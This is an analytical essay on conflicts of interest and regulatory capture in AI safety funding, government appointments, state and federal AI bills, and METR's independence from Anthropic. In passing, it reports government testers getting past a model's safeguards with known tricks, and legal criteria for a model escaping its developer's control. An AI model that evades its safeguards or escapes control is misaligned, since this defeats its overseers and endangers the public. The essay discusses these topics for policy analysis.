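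But twenty marginal grants in each group are too few to prove this. If 8 of the friends' grants succeed and 12 of the other group's do, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10 percentage points in the friends' favour to 50 against them. An investigator would need about 95 marginal grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 20 points. Few AI safety funders have made that many, and an outsider can't identify the marginal ones without seeing the votes or scores.

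Whoever runs the test also has to decide what counts as success. If the measure is a job at a well-known lab or another grant from the same funder, connected people may do well because of their connections. Success rates also mislead when a funder deliberately backs long shots, since one enormous success could justify nine failures. The tester would then have to compare the total value of the results, which is much harder to agree on.

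### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

The most notorious grant in AI safety went to OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. (OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit.)

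Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) disclosed personal ties between the funder and OpenAI at the bottom of the page. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few funders would disclose this much about personal relationships, and critics have quoted the disclosure ever since. But Open Philanthropy didn't describe any recusal, and it even listed "informal relationships" between the two staffs among the reasons to expect good communication.

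Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence through a close relationship with a lab that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top scientists. It thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind fitted best, relying largely on its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, so the judgement was not independent unless Open Philanthropy had excluded them, and it didn't say whether it had. Their possible involvement is a better reason for suspicion than the shared house.

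The grant was also unusually large. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI hardly needed the money and mainly gained a respected safety funder's endorsement. Open Philanthropy had expected the amount to surprise people. It said that it would pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, that OpenAI could become extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI had enough other income not to depend on its funding. The prediction about OpenAI's importance has held up very well.

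A fair comparison would need a similar lab where Karnofsky had no friends, and hardly any existed. DeepMind belonged to Google and wasn't offering board seats to charities. Open Philanthropy thought a third company, Vicarious, might qualify but knew too little about its research. A funder with no friends at OpenAI might well have chosen OpenAI too, if it wanted a board seat at a leading lab. It is much less clear whether such a funder would have paid $30 million for the seat or spent the money on independent researchers instead.

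People still argue about what the grant achieved. In a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The same person thought OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but would probably have raised its next funding and created its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019.

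Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance that any ball is a winner. If the grant had been OpenAI's only money, it would have bought

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

or a 26% chance of a breakthrough. For a lab that could already draw on the $1 billion its first backers had talked of giving, 30 more balls would have added almost nothing. So the grant can have sped up OpenAI a lot only if those backers weren't really going to pay. But if they were, Hoffman is right that OpenAI didn't need Open Philanthropy's money.

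Karnofsky defended the decision on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*), saying that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He agreed that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

Karnofsky gave up the board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to launch Anthropic. The same family tie had earlier made the partnership easy. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 but lost her place in 2023.

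OpenAI's governance since then reflects poorly on the grant. Its nonprofit now holds a 26% stake in the business (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*). At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyers argued that the business effectively controls the nonprofit, while OpenAI's lawyers said he was trying to damage a competitor (KIOS, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026).

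None of this proves favouritism, because a grant with a low chance of success can be reasonable even if it fails. In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to consider renewal by asking whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one. An outsider could apply similar tests to every AI safety grant Open Philanthropy made in those years, after marking which ones went to recipients with connections to the funder. On its own, the OpenAI grant shows that Open Philanthropy had a large conflict of interest, declared it, and apparently did little else about it.

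### The Future Fund and Effective Ventures

FTX's Future Fund gave away money much faster, and some of the people running the fund also helped to run organisations that received its money. The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours were legally part of Effective Ventures, a British charity. Two of the charity's trustees also had roles with the donor, Nick Beckstead as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and William MacAskill as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Effective Ventures was holding £3.3 million and a further $300,000 of FTX's money.

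The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry that December and used its legal powers to demand information. Its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), found that the trustees' double roles had made it unclear when they were acting for the charity and when for the FTX Foundation. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, trustees didn't have to disclose potential conflicts of interest when they joined the board, and nobody had trained them to recognise or handle one. The Commission concluded that this had exposed the charity to risk.

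But the Charity Commission found no evidence of "unmanaged conflicts of interest" over the FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. After the collapse, the other trustees excluded the two men from decisions about FTX, set the money aside and later returned about $4.2 million. Both men resigned from the board during the inquiry. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted the favourable finding in its reply and stressed that it had cooperated fully. The Commission's head of investigations said she was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve any conflicts.

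This is evidence in the charity's favour, but it doesn't clear the Future Fund, because the Commission was investigating the recipient. If someone who runs a fund gives too much of its money to a charity where he is also a trustee, the charity benefits. He wrongs the fund's other applicants and perhaps its donor, and protecting them wasn't the Commission's job.

The fund's own figures give some idea of where to look. In June 2022 it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff picked 25 of them, worth about $73 million, an average of nearly $3 million each. An open call for applications produced 69, worth about $26 million, an average of less than $0.4 million each. The fund made most of the rest through "regrantors", people it trusted to recommend grants.

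If the largest grants didn't go through the open call, applicants the staff already knew had an advantage. But an established organisation can also use $3 million more easily than a student with an idea, so the gap in grant size has an innocent explanation. To find out whether the staff held friends to a lower standard, someone would have to identify which of the 262 had ties to the staff and have outsiders judge the results of them all. The bankruptcy has probably made that comparison unreliable, since it interrupted many projects and left grantees worrying that they would have to return the money.

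### Conflict rules at two smaller funders

The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants, often to individuals, and its managers belong to the same circles as the applicants. To the fund's credit, Oliver Habryka, then one of its managers, publicly posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy on the EA Forum in 2020 and invited criticism.

Such rules are hard to write for people who date, live with and work for each other. If a manager must step aside for every acquaintance, the decision may fall to whoever knows least about the work, which Li's results suggest can lead to worse decisions. Publishing every tie could reveal to future employers a relationship with a manager that an applicant wants to keep private. A fund could instead give the full list of ties to an outside auditor, who would publish only the totals.

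The Survival and Flourishing Fund shares decisions among several "recommenders". Each estimates how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, and a computer simulation then has them take turns allocating money to whatever they value most. An organisation can therefore win a grant because one recommender values it highly, even if the others are indifferent. This protects unusual ideas that a committee would have voted down. But it also makes one friend on the panel more useful to an applicant than in Sweden, where the council averaged five reviewers' scores, so it is more important to keep applicants' friends off the panel.

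Both funds publish their grants, so outsiders could start by marking which recipients have ties to the fund. They would still need the rejected applicants and their scores for comparison. Either fund could provide that comparison without naming anyone by publishing how often connected and unconnected applicants with similar scores got money.

### Appointments to government AI institutes

In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the government's new AI Safety Institute, which was to test frontier models. He had invented an important method for training language models from human feedback. He had also once shared a house with the chief executive of a company whose models he would help to test. A month before the announcement, the news site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, had reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency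 were threatening to resign over his expected appointment and his links to effective altruism.

Raimondo answered such doubts only in general terms, saying she had picked the best people in their fields. Christiano was certainly qualified, but outsiders can't see the shortlist, so they can't tell whether she passed over somebody equally good with fewer ties. The same announcement named Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist known for criticising rich donors' power, as a senior adviser, so she evidently wasn't hiring from only one circle.

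Britain had faced a more conventional conflict of interest in 2023, when it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that became its own AI Safety Institute. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models. A regulator can require an investor to do that, but a sale can't remove a conflict that comes from friendship. Recusal, the usual remedy, would have kept Christiano away from one of the few companies his institute existed to test.

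Later decisions are therefore a more practical test of an appointment than the hiring itself. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The American testers reported that known tricks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, and added that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. This was unflattering to a company run by Christiano's former housemate. Two reports are too few to establish even-handedness, but anyone can extend the comparison by checking whether an institute runs the same tests on each lab's models, allows the same time for them and reports the failures equally plainly.

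## Testing AI laws for regulatory capture

A law written to suit an AI lab could help it for decades, far longer than a lenient test report, which might help for a few months. David Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting such a law. His accusation is easier to check than most accusations against AI safety, because legislatures publish bills, companies take positions on them, and anyone can compare successive drafts.

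### What an accuser has to prove

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought scholars often diagnosed capture on thin evidence, so they proposed a demanding standard in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone alleging capture has to identify the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and plausibly caused the shift.

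Carpenter and Moss call capture *strong* if the public would be better off with no regulation, and *weak* if the rules are still worth having but do less good than they should. Carpenter also describes *corrosive* capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Sacks alleged something closer to George Stigler's theory, in which firms use rules to keep competitors out.

The public interest is hardest to establish for AI because people disagree so much about the danger. Someone alleging capture can partly avoid that disagreement by comparing a bill with what its sponsor earlier said the public needed, or by comparing the bill's text before and after lobbying.

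The form of a rule can be evidence of capture, but shared support for it proves nothing by itself. In Bruce Yandle's example, bootleggers and Baptists both wanted the shops shut on Sundays. American power stations could have cut sulphur pollution in the 1970s by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. In 1977 Congress instead required new coal-fired stations to fit expensive scrubbers whatever coal they burned. Environmentalists supported this, and so did eastern mining interests, whose high-sulphur coal would otherwise have lost customers. Someone who cared only about clean air had little reason to insist on the expensive method. The equivalent in an AI law would be a clause that helps a lab and that safety campaigners wouldn't have written on their own.

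### Studies of influence on AI policy

For a 2024 study of capture in American AI policy, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts. Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider at all. Thirteen described advocacy, ten capture of academic research, nine information management, seven cultural capture through status, and seven media capture. These counts measure how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often it changed a law. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals.

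Two papers from 2025 link capture specifically to AI safety. Metcalf's "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" discusses the risk that companies will capture safety rules. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety practices, such as evaluating their own models, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. A lab doing this would advertise its voluntary tests and resist compulsory ones. A lab's support for compulsory outside audits would therefore count against their theory, unless the lab could choose a friendly auditor.

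In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for capture through information, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is mild evidence against this kind of capture, but the study doesn't cover private meetings, and a comment with few citations can still persuade an official.

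### Whether the rules crush start-ups

If Sacks's theory is right, we would expect a safety law to burden small companies more than Anthropic. The table compares three state measures with the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026.

| Measure | Developers covered | Notable supporters | Notable opponents | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Encode, Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Legislators dropped a proposed regulator and limited enforcement before harm occurs |
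| California SB 53 (law since 2025) | Main duties: those above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Encode, Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Legislators dropped compulsory outside audits |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed in 2026) | Only the largest | Secure AI Project, OpenAI, Anthropic | American Innovators Network, trade groups | It added the audits that SB 53 lacks |
| Anthropic's federal draft (2026) | In the framework behind it, those with very large models and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Anthropic | Encode and other safety advocates | Anthropic promised to rewrite the clauses overriding state law |

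These measures would be a poor way to hold back an ordinary start-up, because a company that builds an app on somebody else's model wouldn't come near the thresholds. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss dangerous smaller ones. That narrow coverage is evidence against the idea that incumbents designed the bill to burden small firms.

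SB 53 doesn't fully exempt smaller companies, because those that train a model above 10²⁶ operations still have some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that today's frontier model will soon be ordinary, so a fixed computing threshold eventually reaches smaller firms that may struggle to comply. Ball would regulate large companies instead of large models, and SB 53's revenue test partly does this. He had opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53's "measure of legislative restraint", according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking With Tech Opposition*.

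A firm just over the revenue line has a better reason to complain than a start-up does. Suppose that complying costs every covered company $5 million a year, an invented figure. Then

burden = compliance cost ÷ annual revenue

A company with revenue of $500 million would pay 1% of it. Anthropic would pay about 0.01%, since its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. So a rule can spare start-ups and still take a share of revenue nearly a hundred times larger from a mid-sized rival. But 1% of revenue is unlikely to put anyone out of business, and few companies of that size train frontier models.

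SB 53 also required little new from Anthropic, which described the law as formalising practices that responsible labs already followed. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that 16 companies had promised in May 2024 to publish frameworks for severe risks, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. Anthropic's support for the law was therefore weak evidence of self-sacrifice. It would also have been a poor way to hurt Anthropic's main rivals, because they had already done much of the work.

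Anthropic had a commercial reason to want SB 53. It argued that without the law, labs would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. A company that wants to keep an expensive programme benefits if its rivals must keep theirs. If the programmes work, the public benefits too, so the bootlegger's commercial motive coincides with the Baptist's concern for the public.

Lobbying changed the California bills in the opposite direction from what Sacks's theory predicts. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators removed the proposed regulator and relied more on penalties after harm. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and it then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not firmly endorse it. The changes reduced the bill's burden on every covered company. That could be a small example of corrosive capture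 if the public needed the earlier version, but it is not evidence of a plan to overload competitors with paperwork.

In 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Legislators had removed the bill's audit requirement earlier in the same month. Dario Amodei later wrote, in a reply reprinted by thezvi, that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Anthropic's letters and meeting notes from that summer would be better evidence than his word. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety policies.

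The big labs don't always agree, either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic sided with Encode and the Secure AI Project on the bill, while OpenAI objected and suggested something closer to the Illinois law. This split between two of the largest labs doesn't fit Stigler's theory, in which large companies want the same barrier against newcomers.

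A subtler version of Sacks's theory is still possible. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to "lock in its own dominance". If a law froze all frontier development, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that some of Amodei's proposals that November would slow development, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a more capable new model to improve future ones. But such a wait would start when a lab finished a more capable model, so it would delay the leader first and give the others time to catch up. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days on itself, and a trial closer to the length Amodei wants to impose on everyone would be more convincing.

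### Anthropic's federal draft

Anthropic's own draft bill is much stronger evidence against the company. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Safety campaigners had wanted most of these requirements, but they hadn't asked for the limits the draft would place on governments.

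According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk that met SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

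The draft would also *pre-empt* state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, meaning that federal law would override them. In comments collected by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of Encode thought one clause would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a dangerous model. He concluded that the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. Eight states suing OpenAI have already asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

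Carpenter and Moss's standard is easier to apply here than usual because Anthropic had already said what it thought the public needed. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed pre-emption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing. The New York politician Alex Bores argued that the draft was weaker than that framework and, in places, than state law. If he is right, the draft failed Anthropic's own test, and readers can judge that without settling how dangerous AI is.

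Anthropic's draft can be compared with the rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave regulators almost no power to write further rules and made an emergency shutdown harder. He thought Anthropic's draft was better on auditors' access to information.

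Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for both weaknesses, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers. Anthropic has grounds for this fear, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But Anthropic would want the same clause whether it cared about protecting the country from an abusive president or protecting its own sales, so we can't infer its motive from the clause.

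Anthropic's response to an alternative might help show whether its motive is commercial. Zvi Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. Quick judicial review would guard against abuse while leaving the government able to act in an emergency. If Anthropic rejected this proposal and kept its higher bar for taking a model down, a commercial motive would become more likely.

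Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement reprinted in the thezvi post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said it was a proposal for discussion, and that the bar for blocking a model couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. Mowshowitz objected that the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't have met the draft's thresholds. He is right about the threshold for blocking a model, but Cimino said the draft would require a lab to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

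Cimino also promised to revise the clauses on pre-emption. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company admitted its wording was "not precise enough". This resembles its explanation that some of its severance agreements had been "unclear". Calvin's reading may have gone further than Anthropic intended, but the decision to override the states on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting was deliberate.

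By 30 November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. This is called *floor* pre-emption, while a *ceiling* stops states from going further. The change removed the most suspicious part of the draft, and campaigners can fairly take some credit for it. But Democrats had won both houses of Congress earlier that month, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan announced on 19 November that the FRONTIER Act would use a floor too. Anthropic may have been persuaded, or it may have dropped the ceiling because it could no longer get one.

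The draft therefore doesn't prove regulatory capture. Congress never passed it, so it didn't change policy, and the evidence about Anthropic's intent is mixed. It does show a safety-minded company asking for a protection from governments that campaigners thought was dangerous. The bootleggers and Baptists were also no longer allied. Calvin, whose organisation had worked on the same side as Anthropic over SB 53, wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry".

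### Who chooses the auditor

Compulsory audits could help the labs rather than burden them if the labs choose and pay auditors who want repeat business. Anthropic's draft would let a lab pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

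Good evidence from outside AI supports this worry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got auditors who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Under the new one, they reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A ban on fees that depend on results wouldn't have fixed the old system, because auditors would still have wanted to please the factories so they would be hired again.

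An earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft from June 2026 would have required audits by licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Licensing lets the government remove a bad auditor, but the lab still chooses among the licensed ones. Cimino said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". The Gujarat design, which assigns auditors by lottery, is an obvious candidate, but very few organisations can test a frontier model, so the lottery would have few to draw from.

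California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, carried a greater risk of capture. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and in its original form a developer could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. Ball had proposed a similar system, in which companies that volunteered for private oversight would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The government would supervise the private bodies to stop them from lowering their standards to attract companies. He argued that competing private bodies could adapt faster than a government agency.

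Capture is more tempting when a lenient reviewer can give a lab legal protection. Under SB 315, a lenient auditor spares a lab some embarrassment. Under the original SB 813, a lenient certifier could have saved it from paying victims. The people the model harmed would have borne that loss, not the bill's sponsor or the lab's rivals, so asking whether the bill hurts start-ups would have missed the problem. A company that voluntarily met a genuinely higher standard would have earned some protection, so the quality of the certifiers mattered a great deal.

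AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required auditors to register with the state and allowed people to report misconduct by auditors. This would not directly benefit any frontier lab. But if registration became expensive, large consultancies could afford it more easily than small nonprofits, and the labs could end up with fewer and more commercial auditors.

### Money against regulation

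Companies also spend money to prevent AI rules. Leading the Future, the political group connected to OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres and hundreds of thousands of dollars on Representative Rob Menendez, according to Transformer. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, endorsed Illinois's SB 315 only after the bill had passed. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, had opposed the bill. An endorsement made after the vote could not affect the result, so it is very weak evidence that the donors wanted the law.

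Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a journalist whom thezvi quotes. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action shows that both sides are spending money. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, spending helps establish that a company acted, and perhaps what it intended, but not that policy changed or that the spending caused the change.

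Industry has lost several of these fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. However, Congress hadn't passed a federal AI law by the end of November. Lobbyists who want no law can succeed because legislators are busy or divided, which leaves no altered clause for an investigator to find.

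Opponents of state laws have public-spirited arguments too. A small company may find fifty sets of rules harder to follow than one strict set. CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, so it counts as advocacy until someone without a stake can reproduce it. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* makes a more serious offer than pre-emption with nothing in return. It proposes a three-year pause on certain state AI laws, combined with compulsory disclosure by frontier developers.

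Colorado may be the best place to look for capture that weakens regulation. In 2024 it passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

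Policy clearly shifted in the companies' favour, and at least one of them had acted to bring that about. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the Justice Department's suit might have been enough to change it without xAI's. The old law may also have been a bad one, and a legislature that repeals a clumsy rule may be serving the public. Records of who met the legislators and whose wording ended up in the replacement would be more useful for judging whether this was capture than another list of donations.

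## A worked case: is METR independent of Anthropic?

Donations are also the main evidence in the best-known accusation against METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews labs' safety claims. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside frontier labs, the commentator Kevin Bass argued in a long post on X that METR couldn't judge Anthropic fairly. The post had nearly five million views by the time Protos published *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which relayed the claims without checking them.

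Bass's argument is a chain. Dustin Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic, the stake helps to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, they fund METR, and METR writes suspiciously kind reviews of Anthropic. Bass added that Coefficient's money also pays for frightening journalism, through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that this pushes up the value of the shares. (Coefficient has given Tarbell $3.7 million in two awards. Tarbell says that its donors don't control its reporting.)

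The two accusations predict opposite behaviour. A lenient watchdog would understate the danger of Anthropic's models, and an alarmist one would overstate it. An accuser has to choose one accusation, because almost any review would fit one or the other.

### The chain from Moskovitz to METR

The stake exists, but its size is uncertain. The available figures come from Forbes, which reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes estimated that the shares were worth $500 million by November 2025, and later put them at no more than 0.8% of the company. Protos applied the 0.8% to Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion and got an upper limit of over $7 billion. Anthropic was worth $380 billion early in 2026, so $500 million a few months before was probably a little more than 0.13% of the company. Ignoring dilution and sales,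 the two Forbes figures imply a stake worth between $2 billion and $12 billion at this November's valuation of $1.5 trillion.

It is also unclear which nonprofit holds the shares. Moskovitz said they were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", and Alexander Berger said they hadn't literally gone to Coefficient. The latest tax filing from Good Ventures' foundation reports $10.1 billion in assets. It names hundreds of public companies but groups private investments into general categories, so it doesn't show whether the foundation holds a stake in Anthropic.

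Moskovitz's reply addresses the suggestion that he is enriching himself. But a foundation whose shares rise can give away more and have more influence, so it still has an interest in Anthropic's success. If a harsh review took 1% off a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the owner of 0.8% would lose $120 million. That is more than the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August after six months of fundraising. The loss would matter to METR only if METR depended on the owner.

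There is no public evidence that Good Ventures or Coefficient funds METR, and METR names neither among its donors. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a scheme housed at the conference organisation TED. Its donor list also includes the Pew, Packard and Sijbrandij foundations, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. One of Bass's readers, quoted by Protos, rightly wrote that there would be an obvious conflict if any of Coefficient's board members were large donors to METR, but didn't name one who was.

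The closest thing to a direct payment is a 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, to Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of. METR says this money stayed separate from its own. Outsiders can't verify this, but even if METR had spent all of it, a 2022 grant would give Moskovitz little power over a review written in 2026.

METR's donor list isn't complete, however. It ends with "many others", and it includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. These funds combine many people's donations and allocate them together, so the list wouldn't show whether Moskovitz or an Anthropic shareholder had given to one. METR also thanks Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, so an Anthropic investor probably does help fund METR, through fewer steps than in Bass's chain.

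Knowing how much each donor gave would settle most of this. Epoch AI publishes the size of its larger donations, but METR only names its donors, so outsiders can't calculate how concentrated its funding is. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that it sorts into six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Some donors may have good reasons for wanting privacy, but METR could publish the percentage each donor gave without the name. It could also ask the pooled funds whether anyone with a large stake in a lab had given to them.

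Anthropic directly gives METR one valuable thing, free *tokens*, the units of text by which labs measure and charge for the use of their models. OpenAI, xAI and others do the same. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and doesn't say what they would have cost. In an earlier fundraising post on the EA Forum, METR named free access as one of its "conflicting incentives". The tokens are a better reason for concern than the Moskovitz stake, because Anthropic itself could withdraw them. But since several rival labs also provide them, METR would have a reason to go easy on labs in general, not to favor Anthropic.

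### Friends, former employers and donors who work at labs

Infobae reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as one would expect in this field. It also reports that David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's staff and investors. It adds that there is no evidence that METR takes instructions from Anthropic or that the two have coordinated a plan for regulatory capture.

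METR's ties to OpenAI are at least as easy to find. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI complaining that its research was turning into advocacy, is on METR's technical staff. So is Ajeya Cotra, whose husband, Christiano, also worked at OpenAI. Even if former employers do bias evaluators, Cunningham could be biased for or against OpenAI. These ties are consistent with homophily and do little to show which lab METR would favour.

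Where METR's staff hope to work next may matter more to its independence than where they worked before. METR wrote in its fundraising post that it hires people who might otherwise work at frontier labs and has to compete with the labs' pay. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to be agreeable now, whoever funds METR. A record of where METR's staff go when they leave, and how soon, would help outsiders judge how common this is.

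METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports. According to its conflict policy, as quoted by Protos, METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Friendships are harder to avoid than payments, though. A researcher can stay out of a review of a friend's work, but recusal didn't prevent favouritism in the Swedish fellowship study. A disclosure would therefore be more useful if it listed who had ties to the lab, what they did on the review, and whether their colleagues knew about the ties.

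METR has tightened its rule on donations from lab employees. When it wrote the fundraising post, it was open to these donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Under that rule, METR could have got 49% of its income from Anthropic's engineers. It now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

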